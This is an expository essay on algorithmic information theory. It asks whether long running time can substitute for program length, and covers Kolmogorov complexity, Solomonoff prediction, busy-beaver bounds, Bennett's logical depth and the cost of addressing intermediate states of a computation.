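# Short Programs, Long Computations: Whether Running Time Can Replace Description Length, and What That Does to Simplicity Arguments

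## What do program length and running time measure, and how does a simplicity prior use them?

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a general rule for predicting the next observation from past ones, and his rule gives more initial credence to hypotheses that have shorter programs. It is an exact version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. How good a version it is depends partly on how long the programs take to run, which their length does not measure.

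The digits of pi show the gap between program length and running time. Gibbons's *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi* reproduces a two-line C program that prints the first 15,000 digits, and adds a Haskell program of fewer than 200 characters that keeps printing digits until the computer runs out of memory. At eight bits a character, the Haskell program is less than 1,600 bits long, while a billion decimal digits take about 3.3 billion bits to write out. Measured by program length, the billion-digit string is about as simple as a couple of sentences of English. But this measure leaves out the time needed to run the program, and Gibbons concedes that his program is slower than the best methods.

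Even the best methods take time to compute many digits of pi. HWBOT's *y-cruncher* rankings, in which enthusiasts race to compute ten billion digits with highly optimised software, list a record of 35.5 seconds from February 2026 and a time of just over six hours for an old single-core chip. A computation of 314 trillion digits ran continuously for 110 days, according to TechRadar's *Anyone for a slice of record pi*. A program that stops at 314 trillion digits need be only about 20 bits longer than one that stops at a billion, because only the stopping point changes.

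### Program length as a measure of complexity

Counting the bits in a program requires a fixed machine to run it on. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Some of these machines are universal: given a coded description of any other machine, a universal machine can imitate it. Ordinary programming languages are universal too, if one ignores the limits of memory. Fix one such machine and call it U. A program is then a string of bits fed to U, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

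K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, contrast a thousand nines in a row, which a one-line loop prints, with a thousand random digits, for which no program does much better than quoting the digits in full. The digits of pi look like the random ones and belong with the nines.

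Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that U can determine from the bits alone where a program ends. A simple way to arrange this is to put the program's length in front of it in binary, with each digit doubled, followed by the pair 01 to mark the end of the length. For a 1,000-bit program, this header adds 22 bits. No valid program is then the beginning of another. If a fair coin supplies U's input, the flips spell out a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ. They can never spell out two programs at once, so the sum of 2^−length over all programs cannot exceed 1. This result, Kraft's inequality, allows lengths to serve as probabilities.

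The choice of U is arbitrary up to a point. If V is a second universal machine, then U has a program, c bits long, that interprets V. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V makes U produce the same output as V, so K measured on U is at most K measured on V plus c, with the same c for every string. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

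A constant of a few hundred or a few thousand bits makes no important difference for a billion digits of pi, but it can outweigh everything else for a string of forty bits. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however intricate, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, because one can build the string into the machine. They answer that such a machine is unnatural, and suggest the test that natural machines have short interpreters for one another. They also admit that this test needs an agreed machine to start from, and that there isn't one. The same problem can affect any argument that rests on a gap of a few dozen bits between two hypotheses, since each bit doubles the odds.

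### From lengths to predictions

The universal prior gives each program the weight 2^−length, its chance of coming up in the coin-flipping experiment. Each string gets the total weight of the programs that output it. For prediction, programs may run forever, and Solomonoff's M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the data x.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs by treating all bit strings of some great length N as equally likely programs. A core program of ℓ bits that ignores whatever comes after it accounts for 2^(N−ℓ) of the 2^N strings, a share of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's share. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, contrasts this with the sceptic's assumption that every history of the world is equally likely, which would make the past no guide to the future. The past does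 become a guide when every code is equally likely, because many codes share the same short working part. Lang guesses that the idea of the world coming from a random code is only a useful model.

To predict the next bit, one conditions on the string x seen so far, which gives bit b a probability of M(xb)/M(x). A toy machine with four programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share at the start | Share after a first bit of 0 |
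|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 000000… | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 4 bits | 010101… | 1/16 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C | 5 bits | 001100… | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| D | 5 bits | 111111… | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 |

The four weights add up to 1/4, and dividing each by that total gives the starting shares. A, B and C all begin with 0, so the predictor gives a first bit of 0 the probability 7/8. If the first bit is 0, D drops out, because one wrong bit rules out a deterministic program. The other three keep their weights, so their shares grow in proportion, and the ratios between them are still those set by their lengths. For the second bit, A and C predict 0, with a combined share of 5/7, and B predicts 1, with 2/7.

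The table has no column for running time because the calculation doesn't use it. If C took a trillion steps per bit and A took only one, no figure in the table would change.

### What the error bound promises

Log loss scores such forecasts: a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a loss of log2(1/p) bits. If B is the true source in the toy example, the loss is 0.19 bits on the first digit, 1.81 on the second, and zero after that, since only B is left. The total is exactly 2 bits, which equals log2(1/s), where s = 1/4 is B's starting share.

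The general case works the same way. Let μ be the true source, possibly a random one, with a program of L bits. The mixture M contains μ with a weight of about 2^−L, so that M(x) ≥ 2^−L μ(x) for every x, give or take a constant factor. Taking logarithms,

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + L.

The left side is the universal predictor's total loss on the data x, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a forecaster who knew the source from the start. So over all time, the universal predictor loses at most about L bits more than that forecaster. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the bound against any rival machine, and notes that a poor enough choice of U can make it arbitrarily loose.

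A forecaster who gives each possible decimal digit of pi a one-in-ten chance has a log loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 billion bits for the first billion digits. The universal predictor, on a machine that reads Haskell, has a total log loss of less than about 1,600 bits over all the digits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the result in terms of error probabilities. If a k-bit program computes the sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 (about 0.69k) plus a constant.

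The bound does not determine when those errors occur. If C is the true source in the toy example, the predictor's error is 0.19 bits on the first digit, 0.49 on the second and 2.32 on the third, which is the first digit where C differs from A. The large error can be delayed for as long as we like. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. The predictor assigns a steadily higher probability to zero, so its error at the switch is about K(l) bits. For a typical l of around a million, that is about 20 bits. Since the program for the sequence is little more than the number l, nearly all of the total error the bound allows occurs in that one step, after a million almost perfect predictions.

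Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after n ones in a row, the predictor assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K(n) to a zero coming next. This probability is a little higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. They defend this odd result as sensible caution, arguing that simple numbers mark significant points more often than other numbers do.

Past data can tighten the guarantee. Chernov and colleagues show that after l observations x, the expected future error is at most (K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2, up to a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the source given x as input. In their example, one complicated image repeats for ever. With 512 by 512 pixels and 256^3 colours, the image may take 6.3 million bits to describe, and the original bound allows errors on that scale. After the image has appeared once, K(μ|x) is close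 to zero and so is the future error. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that x will be informative. If the future will differ from the past, K(μ|x) stays large.

The original bound applies to a source that accounts for the entire stream of data, but much real data obeys a rule only in part. Suppose that every second bit repeats the one before it and the remaining bits are free. The predictor's error on the repeated bits tends to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov recently proved that for some choices of the free bits these errors add up to infinity. The limitation is minor in one respect, because no computable source produces such a sequence with positive probability.

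### Length, running time and search time

Neither K nor M depends on running time. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program runs, and M adds up the weights of programs regardless of how long they take. This is also why neither is computable. To establish that K(x) is 1,000, one must show that no program shorter than 1,000 bits outputs x. One can run all the shorter programs in parallel, but at any given moment some are still running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish.

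No program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds N. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of N bits or fewer. The second program would consist of the first, a few extra instructions and the number N, which takes only about log2 N bits to write. For a large enough N, it would be far shorter than N bits, yet it would print a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), avoids this problem by capping running time at t, so one can run every short program up to the cap and check whether it prints x.

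M can still be approximated from below by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight to the estimate whenever its output matches the data. The estimate rises towards the true value, though, as Lang notes, one cannot always know how close it is. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that relying on such approximations undermines a familiar defence. Supporters respond to the arbitrariness of U by saying that predictors built on different machines converge as data accumulate, and to uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations, but these approximations do not always converge. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that an approximation can be as close as one likes to the ideal mixture on average and still make errors in a particular environment that grow exponentially with the environment's complexity.

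A short program can take a long time to run, and even one that is both short and fast can be hard to find. A program that quotes a billion digits of pi is 3.3 billion bits long, runs as fast as a computer can copy, and is trivial to write for anyone who has the digits. Gibbons's program is a couple of million times shorter, but it has to compute the digits, which is slower than copying them. Finding it took a classical series for pi, an algorithm by Stanley Rabinowitz and Stan Wagon, and Gibbons's own improvement on that algorithm; a blind search through bit strings of the same length could run to 2^1,600 candidates. A good cipher can generate a long string from a 128-bit key with a short program that runs in an instant, but someone who has only the string may, as far as anyone knows, have to try about 2^128 keys to recover the program.

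*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) is about search time. It obtains efficient sequence prediction only by assuming that one can feasibly estimate time-bounded complexity. The universal predictor doesn't need this assumption because its mixture includes every program from the start, so it doesn't have to search for one.

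## How many bits of description can a long computation replace?

For most strings, a long computation can replace hardly any bits of description. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a program that saves more than c bits. With c = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, likewise state that n fair coin flips produce a string of complexity at least n − c with probability at least 1 − 2^−c. The bound holds however long the programs run, because extra running time neither lets a program print more than one string nor increases the number of short programs.

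Computing does not add much complexity either. Suppose a program of r bits turns a string x into a string y. The shortest program for x, followed by this r-bit program, is then a program for y, so K(y) is at most K(x) + r, plus a small constant for joining the two. In a simulated world with an r-bit rule for getting from one state to the next, a single step can therefore raise K by at most about r bits. A billion steps can raise it by at most about r + 30 bits, because the description needs the rule only once, along with the number of steps, which takes about 30 bits (the length of an address, which the next section examines). The state may fill terabytes when written out, but it still has a program not much longer than the descriptions of the starting state and the rule combined. K can also fall by any amount, for example when a step erases the tape.

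Large savings are therefore possible only for the tiny minority of strings that have short programs. Within that minority they can be enormous.

### A million answers from twenty bits

If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define a string whose i-th bit is 1 if program i eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can compute the whole string, but its first N bits have a description of only about log2 N bits.

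We can describe which of the first N programs halt by giving m, the number that do. Given m, we run all N programs in parallel, one step each in turn, until m of them have halted. We then write 1 for each of those and 0 for each of the others, which can never halt because that would bring the count to m + 1. For N = 2^20, or 1,048,576, m takes about 20 bits. Those bits, plus a fixed number for the procedure, replace more than a million yes-or-no answers.

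This is half of a result from 1968 known as Barzdin's lemma. It applies to any set whose members a program can list in any order, including the set of halting programs. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains that one can't do better than a logarithm in general, because some sets of this kind have tables that need at least log N bits for every N. If the description must also specify N, its length can reach about 2 log N bits for infinitely many N, a result that Daylight and colleagues credit to Kummer.

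The other half of the lemma adds a time limit, which can be any computable function of N, such as N^2, 2^N, or a tower of N twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Barzdin proved that for some listable set, every program that prints the first N entries within the limit has at least c_t × N bits, where c_t is a positive fraction that depends only on the limit. Without the limit, about log N bits are enough. For a generous limit, c_t may be tiny, so the lemma doesn't guarantee much at N = 2^20. But c_t stays fixed as N grows, while log N / N shrinks toward zero.

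The halting table has this property too, provided that the numbering of programs is reasonably compact. For each i, the program "list Barzdin's set until i turns up" halts exactly when i belongs to the set. If the program's number is never more than a fixed multiple of i, the halting table contains Barzdin's table at a constant density, so compressing the halting table quickly would also compress Barzdin's. In an everyday programming language, 20 bits is only two or three characters, so the first million programs would do little of interest, and the lemma matters for larger N.

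### Why the running time outgrows every computable function

The counting procedure has to run until the slowest halting program stops. The busy beaver function, B(k), is the longest running time of any halting program of k bits or fewer. No computable function f(k) is always at least as large as B(k). If one were, running every k-bit program for f(k) steps would solve the halting problem, because any program still running would never stop.

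Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, define B(k) slightly differently, as the largest number that has a program of k bits or fewer. They note that for any computable function t, the program "calculate t at n" produces t(n) and is about log2 n bits plus a constant long. So B(log2 n + constant) is at least t(n). Suppose t(n) is a tower of n twos and n is a million. Then a program only about 20 bits longer than the constant produces a tower of a million twos, and counting up to that number takes at least that many steps.

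### How the description shrinks as the time limit rises

Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. When t is small, the only program certain to finish in time is one that contains x verbatim, so K^t(x) may be as high as the length of x plus a few bits. Raising t allows slower programs, so K^t(x) can fall but never rise. It reaches K(x) once t is at least the running time of the shortest program for x. That program has K(x) bits, so its running time is at most B(K(x)).

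The shortest known description of a billion digits of pi drops abruptly from 3.3 billion bits to less than 2,000 once the time limit allows Gibbons's program to finish. The description of the halting table shrinks more gradually. One can describe the table for the first N programs by giving a number of steps s and listing the j programs that halt only after s steps. Running each program for s steps identifies the others that halt. Each listed program takes about 20 bits when N = 2^20, so a thousand take about 20,000 bits. As s rises, the listed programs halt one by one and drop off the list, until only one remains and the list takes about 20 bits.

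Barzdin's lemma limits how quickly the list of latecomers can shrink. Specifying which j of N entries are latecomers takes at most about H(j/N) × N bits, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2 (1−p). If the share j/N fell to zero under some computable limit, the description would fall below c_t × N bits, which the lemma rules out. So for any computable limit, a fixed share of the entries in Barzdin's table must turn up after it. For a limit with c_t = 1/2, that share is at least 11%.

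Kolmogorov had this curve in mind from the start. Vereshchagin and Shen quote his first paper on complexity, where he says that an object might have very short programs, all of which take an unrealistically long time to run. He planned another paper on how program length depends on running time, but never published it. Vereshchagin and Shen suggest that K^t has had less attention than K partly because it depends more heavily on the choice of machine. Moving from a machine with several tapes to one with a single tape can square the running time, so the invariance theorem holds only if one allows a polynomial change in t as well as a constant number of extra bits.

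They also prove that for any computable method that gives an upper bound on K, including any compression program that always finishes, there is a computable time limit t for which K^t is at least as good a bound on every string. This matters for every practical attempt to measure simplicity. A string that no compression software can shorten has only passed a test with a time limit, and it may still have a short program that takes longer.

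Such strings are easy to specify. Given a time limit t, a procedure can run every program shorter than n − k bits for t(n) steps, then print the first n-bit string that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are fewer than 2^(n−k) of these programs. None of them prints it within the limit, but the procedure eventually does, and it needs little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits. Its running time is roughly 2^(n−k) times the limit, which is huge but computable.

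Daylight and colleagues print the m-th missing string instead of the first, which gives them many examples. They show that among all n-bit strings with programs of a few times log n bits, a constant fraction look incompressible under any given computable time limit. Another constant fraction, such as strings made of a row of zeros followed by a number, have equally short programs that run in linear time. The same method also gives, for each computable limit, a single computable infinite sequence whose first n bits, for every n, take at least n/4 − log n bits to describe within the limit. Without the limit, a program of constant length prints those n bits when given n.

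The game of Hex gives a less contrived example. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Hex can't end in a draw, so one bit per arrangement of stones records whether White can force a win if it is White's turn. A 5-by-5 board has 3^25 arrangements, about 847 billion, so the table of perfect play takes up about 106 gigabytes. The program that fills it in needs only the rules and the principle that White wins if some move leaves Black without a win. It might be a thousand characters long. Changing one number in the program adapts it to an 11-by-11 board, for which the table has about 5 × 10^57 bits, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

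Each entry takes at most 25 look-ups on the smaller board, so computing the whole table takes only moderately longer than printing it, and saving the bits adds very little time. For a short extract, each bit saved takes much more computation. For example, a list of who wins each of a million arrangements of the larger board, picked by some simple rule, is a million bits long and has a short program, but a plain search might go through an astronomical number of continuations to produce it. A cleverer program could be much quicker.

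### Logical depth

Two strings can have equally short programs that take enormously different amounts of time to run. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposes a measure of this difference, which he calls logical depth. He wanted to define what increases when matter organises itself into living things. K doesn't measure this, because it is highest for random strings, which have no organisation.

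Vereshchagin and Shen quote an example from an earlier paper by Bennett of a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the later positions. Bennett argued that the value of such a message is the work its recipient doesn't have to repeat.

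The obvious definition of depth is the running time of the shortest program, but Bennett rejected it because it is too sensitive to the choice of machine. If a 1,000-bit program takes a trillion years and a 1,001-bit program takes a second, a small change to the machine could make the quick one shorter. One can allow programs up to s bits longer than the shortest, but then a single n-bit program counts for more than 2^k programs of n + k bits, although both have the same total weight. So Bennett works with weights. Let P(x) be the total weight of the programs that output x and halt, and P_t(x) the weight of those that do so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

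P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b.

With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps have less than a millionth of the total weight. Bennett compares this to a significance test: one can reject the hypothesis that x arose in fewer than t steps, because such an origin is less likely than tossing b tails in a row.

A nearly equivalent definition is the least time an almost incompressible program takes to produce x. Bennett's later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) connects this version to Occam's razor. If every program that produces x quickly is compressible by s bits, then every quick explanation of x includes s bits of ad hoc assumptions. For example, a program that lists the digits of pi includes each digit as an unexplained fact.

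A random string is shallow because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, so a program that quotes it is about as short as possible, and that program is fast. A row of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A deep string has a short program that runs for a long time, and no program of similar length produces it quickly. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes a description of deep structures as "superficially random but subtly redundant". The second million digits of pi may be an example, but Bennett notes that nobody has proved it. A proof would have to show that no equally simple program produces them much faster, and such proofs are hard to find. Bennett does give one provably deep string. Its program prints the first string missing from a list, and he calls the time and memory it needs "utterly nonphysical".

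Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the slow growth law. Computation can raise K very little, but a long computation can raise depth. Not every long process does so. An old rock, for example, is shallow if a computer can simulate its ageing quickly. The 2012 essay describes a reversible cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. The automaton starts from a simple pattern, and its state grows deeper for as long as it preserves evidence of its past. After about as many steps as the automaton typically takes to return to an earlier state, that evidence has faded and the state is shallow again, because a nearly incompressible program can produce it directly.

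The halting table is deep in the strongest sense, because the time needed exceeds every computable limit as the table grows. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) likewise shows that there is an infinite sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable levels of confidence, rises faster than any computable function.

The same information also exists in a shallow form. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program made of coin flips halts. Its first 20 binary digits determine whether each program of up to 20 bits halts. To find out which do, we run all programs side by side, add 2^−length to a running total whenever one halts, and wait until the total reaches the value of those 20 digits. Any program of up to 20 bits that is still running then will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−20 and make the total too large.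 The digits of Ω are shallow because they are incompressible, so the quickest way to produce them is to copy them out. Turning them into the table takes a busy-beaver amount of time, as the slow growth law requires.

### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that passes every efficient test of randomness. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. The cipher in the first section works as one, with its 128-bit key as the seed. A short, fast program produces its output, so K^t is low even at a modest t and the string is shallow, however hard the key is to find. Bennett calls such a string cryptic, meaning that a near-shortest program for it is hard to compute from the string itself.

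The table compares six strings of a million bits each.

| String | Near-shortest program | Its running time | Deep? | Finding the program from the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Quotes the string | Short | No | Trivial, but no proof that it is the shortest |
| All zeros | A loop | Short | No | Easy |
| Pseudorandom output | Generator and seed | Short | No | Perhaps 2^128 attempts for a 128-bit seed |
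| Later digits of pi | Computes pi, discards the earlier digits | Longer | Possibly | Easy for someone who thinks of pi |
| Halting table | Count of halting programs | Beyond computable limits as the table grows | Yes | No general method |
| Digits of Ω | Quotes the string | Short | No | Trivial, but no proof that it is the shortest |

Most of these strings look like noise to anyone with limited time. Bennett points out that a string that seems random might always be the output of a short, very slow program, and nobody can predict whether such a program will halt. With enormous effort, one can prove that a string is deep by exhibiting the slow program and checking all the quick ones, but one can't prove in general that a string is shallow, because a slower and shorter program might still turn up.

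Bennett also imagines a history of the Earth in which pseudorandom choices replace every chance event. The organisms in this world would have very low K, since the laws, the starting conditions and a seed would determine them all. They would still be about as deep as real organisms, because nearly all the depth comes from the long evolution, while the generator accounts for the saving in bits.

### How much further is the description likely to shrink?

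In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) try to determine how likely it is that more computing would reveal a much shorter program for a string that has long resisted compression. They hope to help learning systems choose what to study, and they consider data interesting when one can expect to compress them further.

They plot K^r(x) against the running time r, call the curve the complexity-runtime profile, and look for drops, where a longer run allows a shorter program. They measure time on the busy-beaver scale, replacing r with the number i for which B(i) = r. On this scale, a string's two key values are its final complexity k and the number m for which B(m) is the time of the last drop. They interpret m as the number of bits that describe the string's structure, and the remaining k − m bits as patternless detail. Vereshchagin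 and Shen had proved that the number of strings sharing any given profile is 2^(k−m), up to a factor polynomial in the length of the string, which makes sense because the patternless bits can take any values.

Suppose the search has reached time B(q), the last drop came at B(m), and the best program so far has h bits. If no drop is left, the string is one of about 2^(h−m) strings. If there is another drop, it comes at B(q) or later, and the string is one of only about 2^(h−q). When all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of another drop is therefore about 2^−(q−m), up to a polynomial factor. This estimate halves each time the search goes from B(q) to B(q+1) without a drop.

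The universal prior, also called the algorithmic prior, gives each string a weight of about 2^−k. Multiplying this by the 2^(k−m′) strings whose last drop comes at B(m′) leaves 2^−m′, so the final complexity k cancels out. The chance of a further drop declines at the same exponential rate, but if one occurs, any size is about equally likely. The speed prior also divides the weight by running time, which grows so much with each further unit on the busy-beaver scale that the chance of another drop is practically nil. The last column below uses h = 1,000 and q = 600.

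| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Expected final length if one occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2^−(q−m) | h − 2 | 998 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 2^−(q−m), but higher by a factor of h − q − 1 | (h + q)/2 | 800 bits |
| Speed | About 0 | (h + q − 1)/2 | 799.5 bits |

In the example, a further drop is 399 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected saving is larger by a factor of (h − q − 1)(h − q)/4, or 39,900. These ratios are less secure than the exponential decline, because the string counts behind them hold only up to a polynomial factor, and 399 and 39,900 are factors of that order. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the same symbol for the unknown factor under both priors, so it cancels. In effect, they assume the factor is about the same for every profile.

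The exponential decline also agrees with an older theorem. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if the shortest description of a string at time B(i) is still well above its final length, the string contains about i bits of information about which programs halt. They also show that a random process has at most a 2^−i chance of producing a string with that much information about any fixed object. Together, these results mean that strings of length n whose descriptions still shrink a lot after time B(i) have a total weight of at most about 2^−i in the universal prior, again up to a polynomial factor. For example, a random program is very unlikely to print a halting table, even though halting tables are extremely compressible.

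No physical computer can run for busy-beaver times, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three small systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program:

- **2-tag systems** rewrite a string by deleting two symbols from the front and adding others at the end. They ran about 120 million of these, with all sets of rules up to a combined length of 13, starting from the string "aaa".
- **Rule 110** is a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation if its row of cells is unlimited. They used a ring of 512 cells and all 34 million or so starting patterns of up to 25 bits. A run ended when a state repeated, and that state was the output.
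- **Brainfuck** is a minimal programming language with eight instructions. They left out the one that reads input and ran all 2.3 billion or so programs of up to 11 instructions.

For each output that came from several programs with different running times, they tracked how the length of the shortest program found changed with the number of steps, and weighted the outputs by each of the three priors. In all three systems, the average further reduction in length was smaller when more steps had passed since the last reduction, and it was larger under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. Under the speed prior, it was not as small as in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where the penalty for time makes less difference because no program finishes very quickly.

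The trend appears in three very different systems, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the busy-beaver scale. But the programs are tiny. Eleven Brainfuck instructions amount to about 31 bits, so even the largest drops save only a few instructions. The step limit also excludes the very slow programs that the theorems are about, and the averages leave out outputs with only one known program.

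## What does it cost to pick out one intermediate result?

The programs in the last section print one result and stop. But a long computation doesn't print most of what it computes. A program that simulates a gas for a trillion steps passes through a trillion states and prints only the last. To make it print the state at step 617,283,940,112 instead, we have to add that number to the program. The number is the state's address, and the longer it is, the less the short program saves.

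### The price of an address

Suppose program p passes through state x at step t. We can build a program for x from the shortest program for p, the shortest program for t, and some fixed instructions: run p for t steps, print the state and stop. So

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(t) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed instructions, the same for every p and t. Nothing has to separate the two pieces, because each is self-delimiting. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that an older version of the theory, whose programs don't mark their own ends, needs a logarithmic number of extra bits to join two of them.

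Specifying a step number never takes many more bits than writing it in binary. Li and Vitanyi's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* gives a self-delimiting code for a number t that takes about log t + 2 log log t bits, with logarithms to base 2. A trillion is about 2^40, so specifying any step up to a trillion takes at most about 51 bits.

In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) apply the same formula to the age of the universe. They count in Planck times, each about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, and find that any duration up to the present age can be described in under 219 bits. If the laws of physics were short and deterministic, describing the present state of the universe would therefore take only about 219 bits more than describing its starting state. In the usual units of entropy, that is about 2 × 10^−21 joules per kelvin, while a gram of melting ice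 gains more than one joule per kelvin. They conclude that entropy can grow at a noticeable rate only if there is randomness, which in classical physics comes from grouping many exact states together.

The computer scientist Aaronson ran into this problem in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* while trying to define how disordered a cup of coffee becomes as milk mixes into it. Complexity of order log t grows much too slowly to match the visible mixing. He offers two repairs. One is to make the mixing rule random, so that the description has to include the random choices. The other is to keep the rule deterministic and tightly limit the running time of the descriptions. A program that replays the history then exceeds the limit, so the shortest permitted description can grow much faster. Under a deterministic rule without this limit, the cup's complexity stays low because short programs may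 run for a long time.

The inequality applies to a complete state. Picking out part of a state requires a second address, for the part's location within it. A terabyte of memory has about 2^43 bit positions, so specifying where to start reading takes up to 54 bits, and specifying how far to read takes a few more.

### Most states need nearly the whole address

Usually, no cleverer description can avoid the address. Suppose that p passes through T different states. By the counting argument in the last section, fewer than 2^k of them have descriptions shorter than k bits. So if k is log T − 10, fewer than one state in a thousand has a complexity below k.

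Knowing p doesn't help with this. Li and Vitanyi prove a nearly identical bound for descriptions that can use another string, such as p, without counting its length. So if the gas simulation's trillion states are all different, about 99.8% of them take at least 30 bits to describe, even for someone who already has the simulation. None takes more than about 51 bits, plus the constant.

Whether 51 bits is a lot depends on the size of the states. If each state is a million bits long and p is a thousand bits long, a typical state has a description of about 1,050 bits, which saves almost 999,000. If p instead runs for 2^900,000 steps without repeating a state, a typical address is about 900,000 bits long, and the saving falls below 100,000. Each doubling of the number of steps adds one bit to the typical address. After 2^1,000,000 steps, p has visited every million-bit state, and a typical address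 is as long as the state itself, so there is no saving left.

The length of the address needed to pick out an intermediate result depends on the number of different states the machine reaches. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle, so no address needs to point beyond the first pass through that cycle.

If the rule is reversible, the inequality also works backwards, because we can recover an earlier state from a later one by running the rule in reverse. The complexity of the state can therefore fall by no more than about K(t) over t steps. The system can lose 1,000 bits only over an interval whose own complexity is about 1,000 bits, which means at least about 2^980 steps. Ebtekar and Hutter note that their version of the second law of thermodynamics requires this K(t) term, because a deterministic system on a very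 long cycle eventually returns to its simple states.

### A tiny program that lists everything

A program that counts in binary from 0 to 2^n − 1, writing each number with n digits, prints every n-bit string. The program consists of a short loop and the number n. For n = 1,000,000, encoding n takes about 29 bits, and the output includes every possible text of 125,000 characters.

To pick out one of these texts, we have to give its position in the list. The string in position x is the number x written in binary, so the position of a text is the text itself. The complete description is the loop plus the million bits we started with. Listing the strings in another order wouldn't help, since most of them have no description much shorter than a million bits.

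The long computation is unnecessary here. Counting up to a typical entry takes around 2^1,000,000 steps, but copying its address to the output gives the same result in about a million.

The same is true of decimal digits. Li and Vitanyi mention Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which strings together all the whole numbers in order. A few lines of code generate it, and it contains every telephone number in the world. The count reaches 5,550,123,456 at digit 54,390,123,450, so the position is one digit longer than the number itself.

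### Why a whole can be simpler than its parts

A very short program can print the complete list of million-bit strings, but nearly every string on the list needs a program about a million bits long to print it alone. K measures the length of the instructions, and printing the whole list requires no instructions about which strings to leave out. A part can therefore be more complex than the whole, which would be impossible if complexity measured how much a thing contains.

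Li and Vitanyi point out that a row of zeros whose length is a power of two may be simpler than a shorter row inside it. To print 2^20 (1,048,576) zeros, a program needs a loop and the number 20, which has five binary digits. To print only the first 741,893 of those zeros, it needs the same loop and, unless 741,893 has some hidden pattern, a number of twenty binary digits.

*Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) makes the same point about the numbers between 0 and 1. One sentence defines them all, but almost any single one has an endless, patternless string of digits. Tegmark argues that quantum mechanics gives our world this structure if the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum system, never collapses to a single outcome. In one of his examples, an experimenter measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up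 or down, and records each as 0 or 1. Without collapse, the final state is a superposition of all 2^n possible records, much as the program that lists every string produces all of them. The experimental set-up and the number n are enough to describe the superposition, but a typical record takes n bits.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, supposes that a program could compute the entire universe, including all its quantum branches, from laws that take about 500 bits to write down. The figure is a placeholder for the length of the true laws. The universe would then have a complexity of 500 bits, while the Earth alone would have far more, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify the Earth's location. Yudkowsky compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape defined by a very simple equation, where describing one particular swirl takes more bits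 than describing the whole set.

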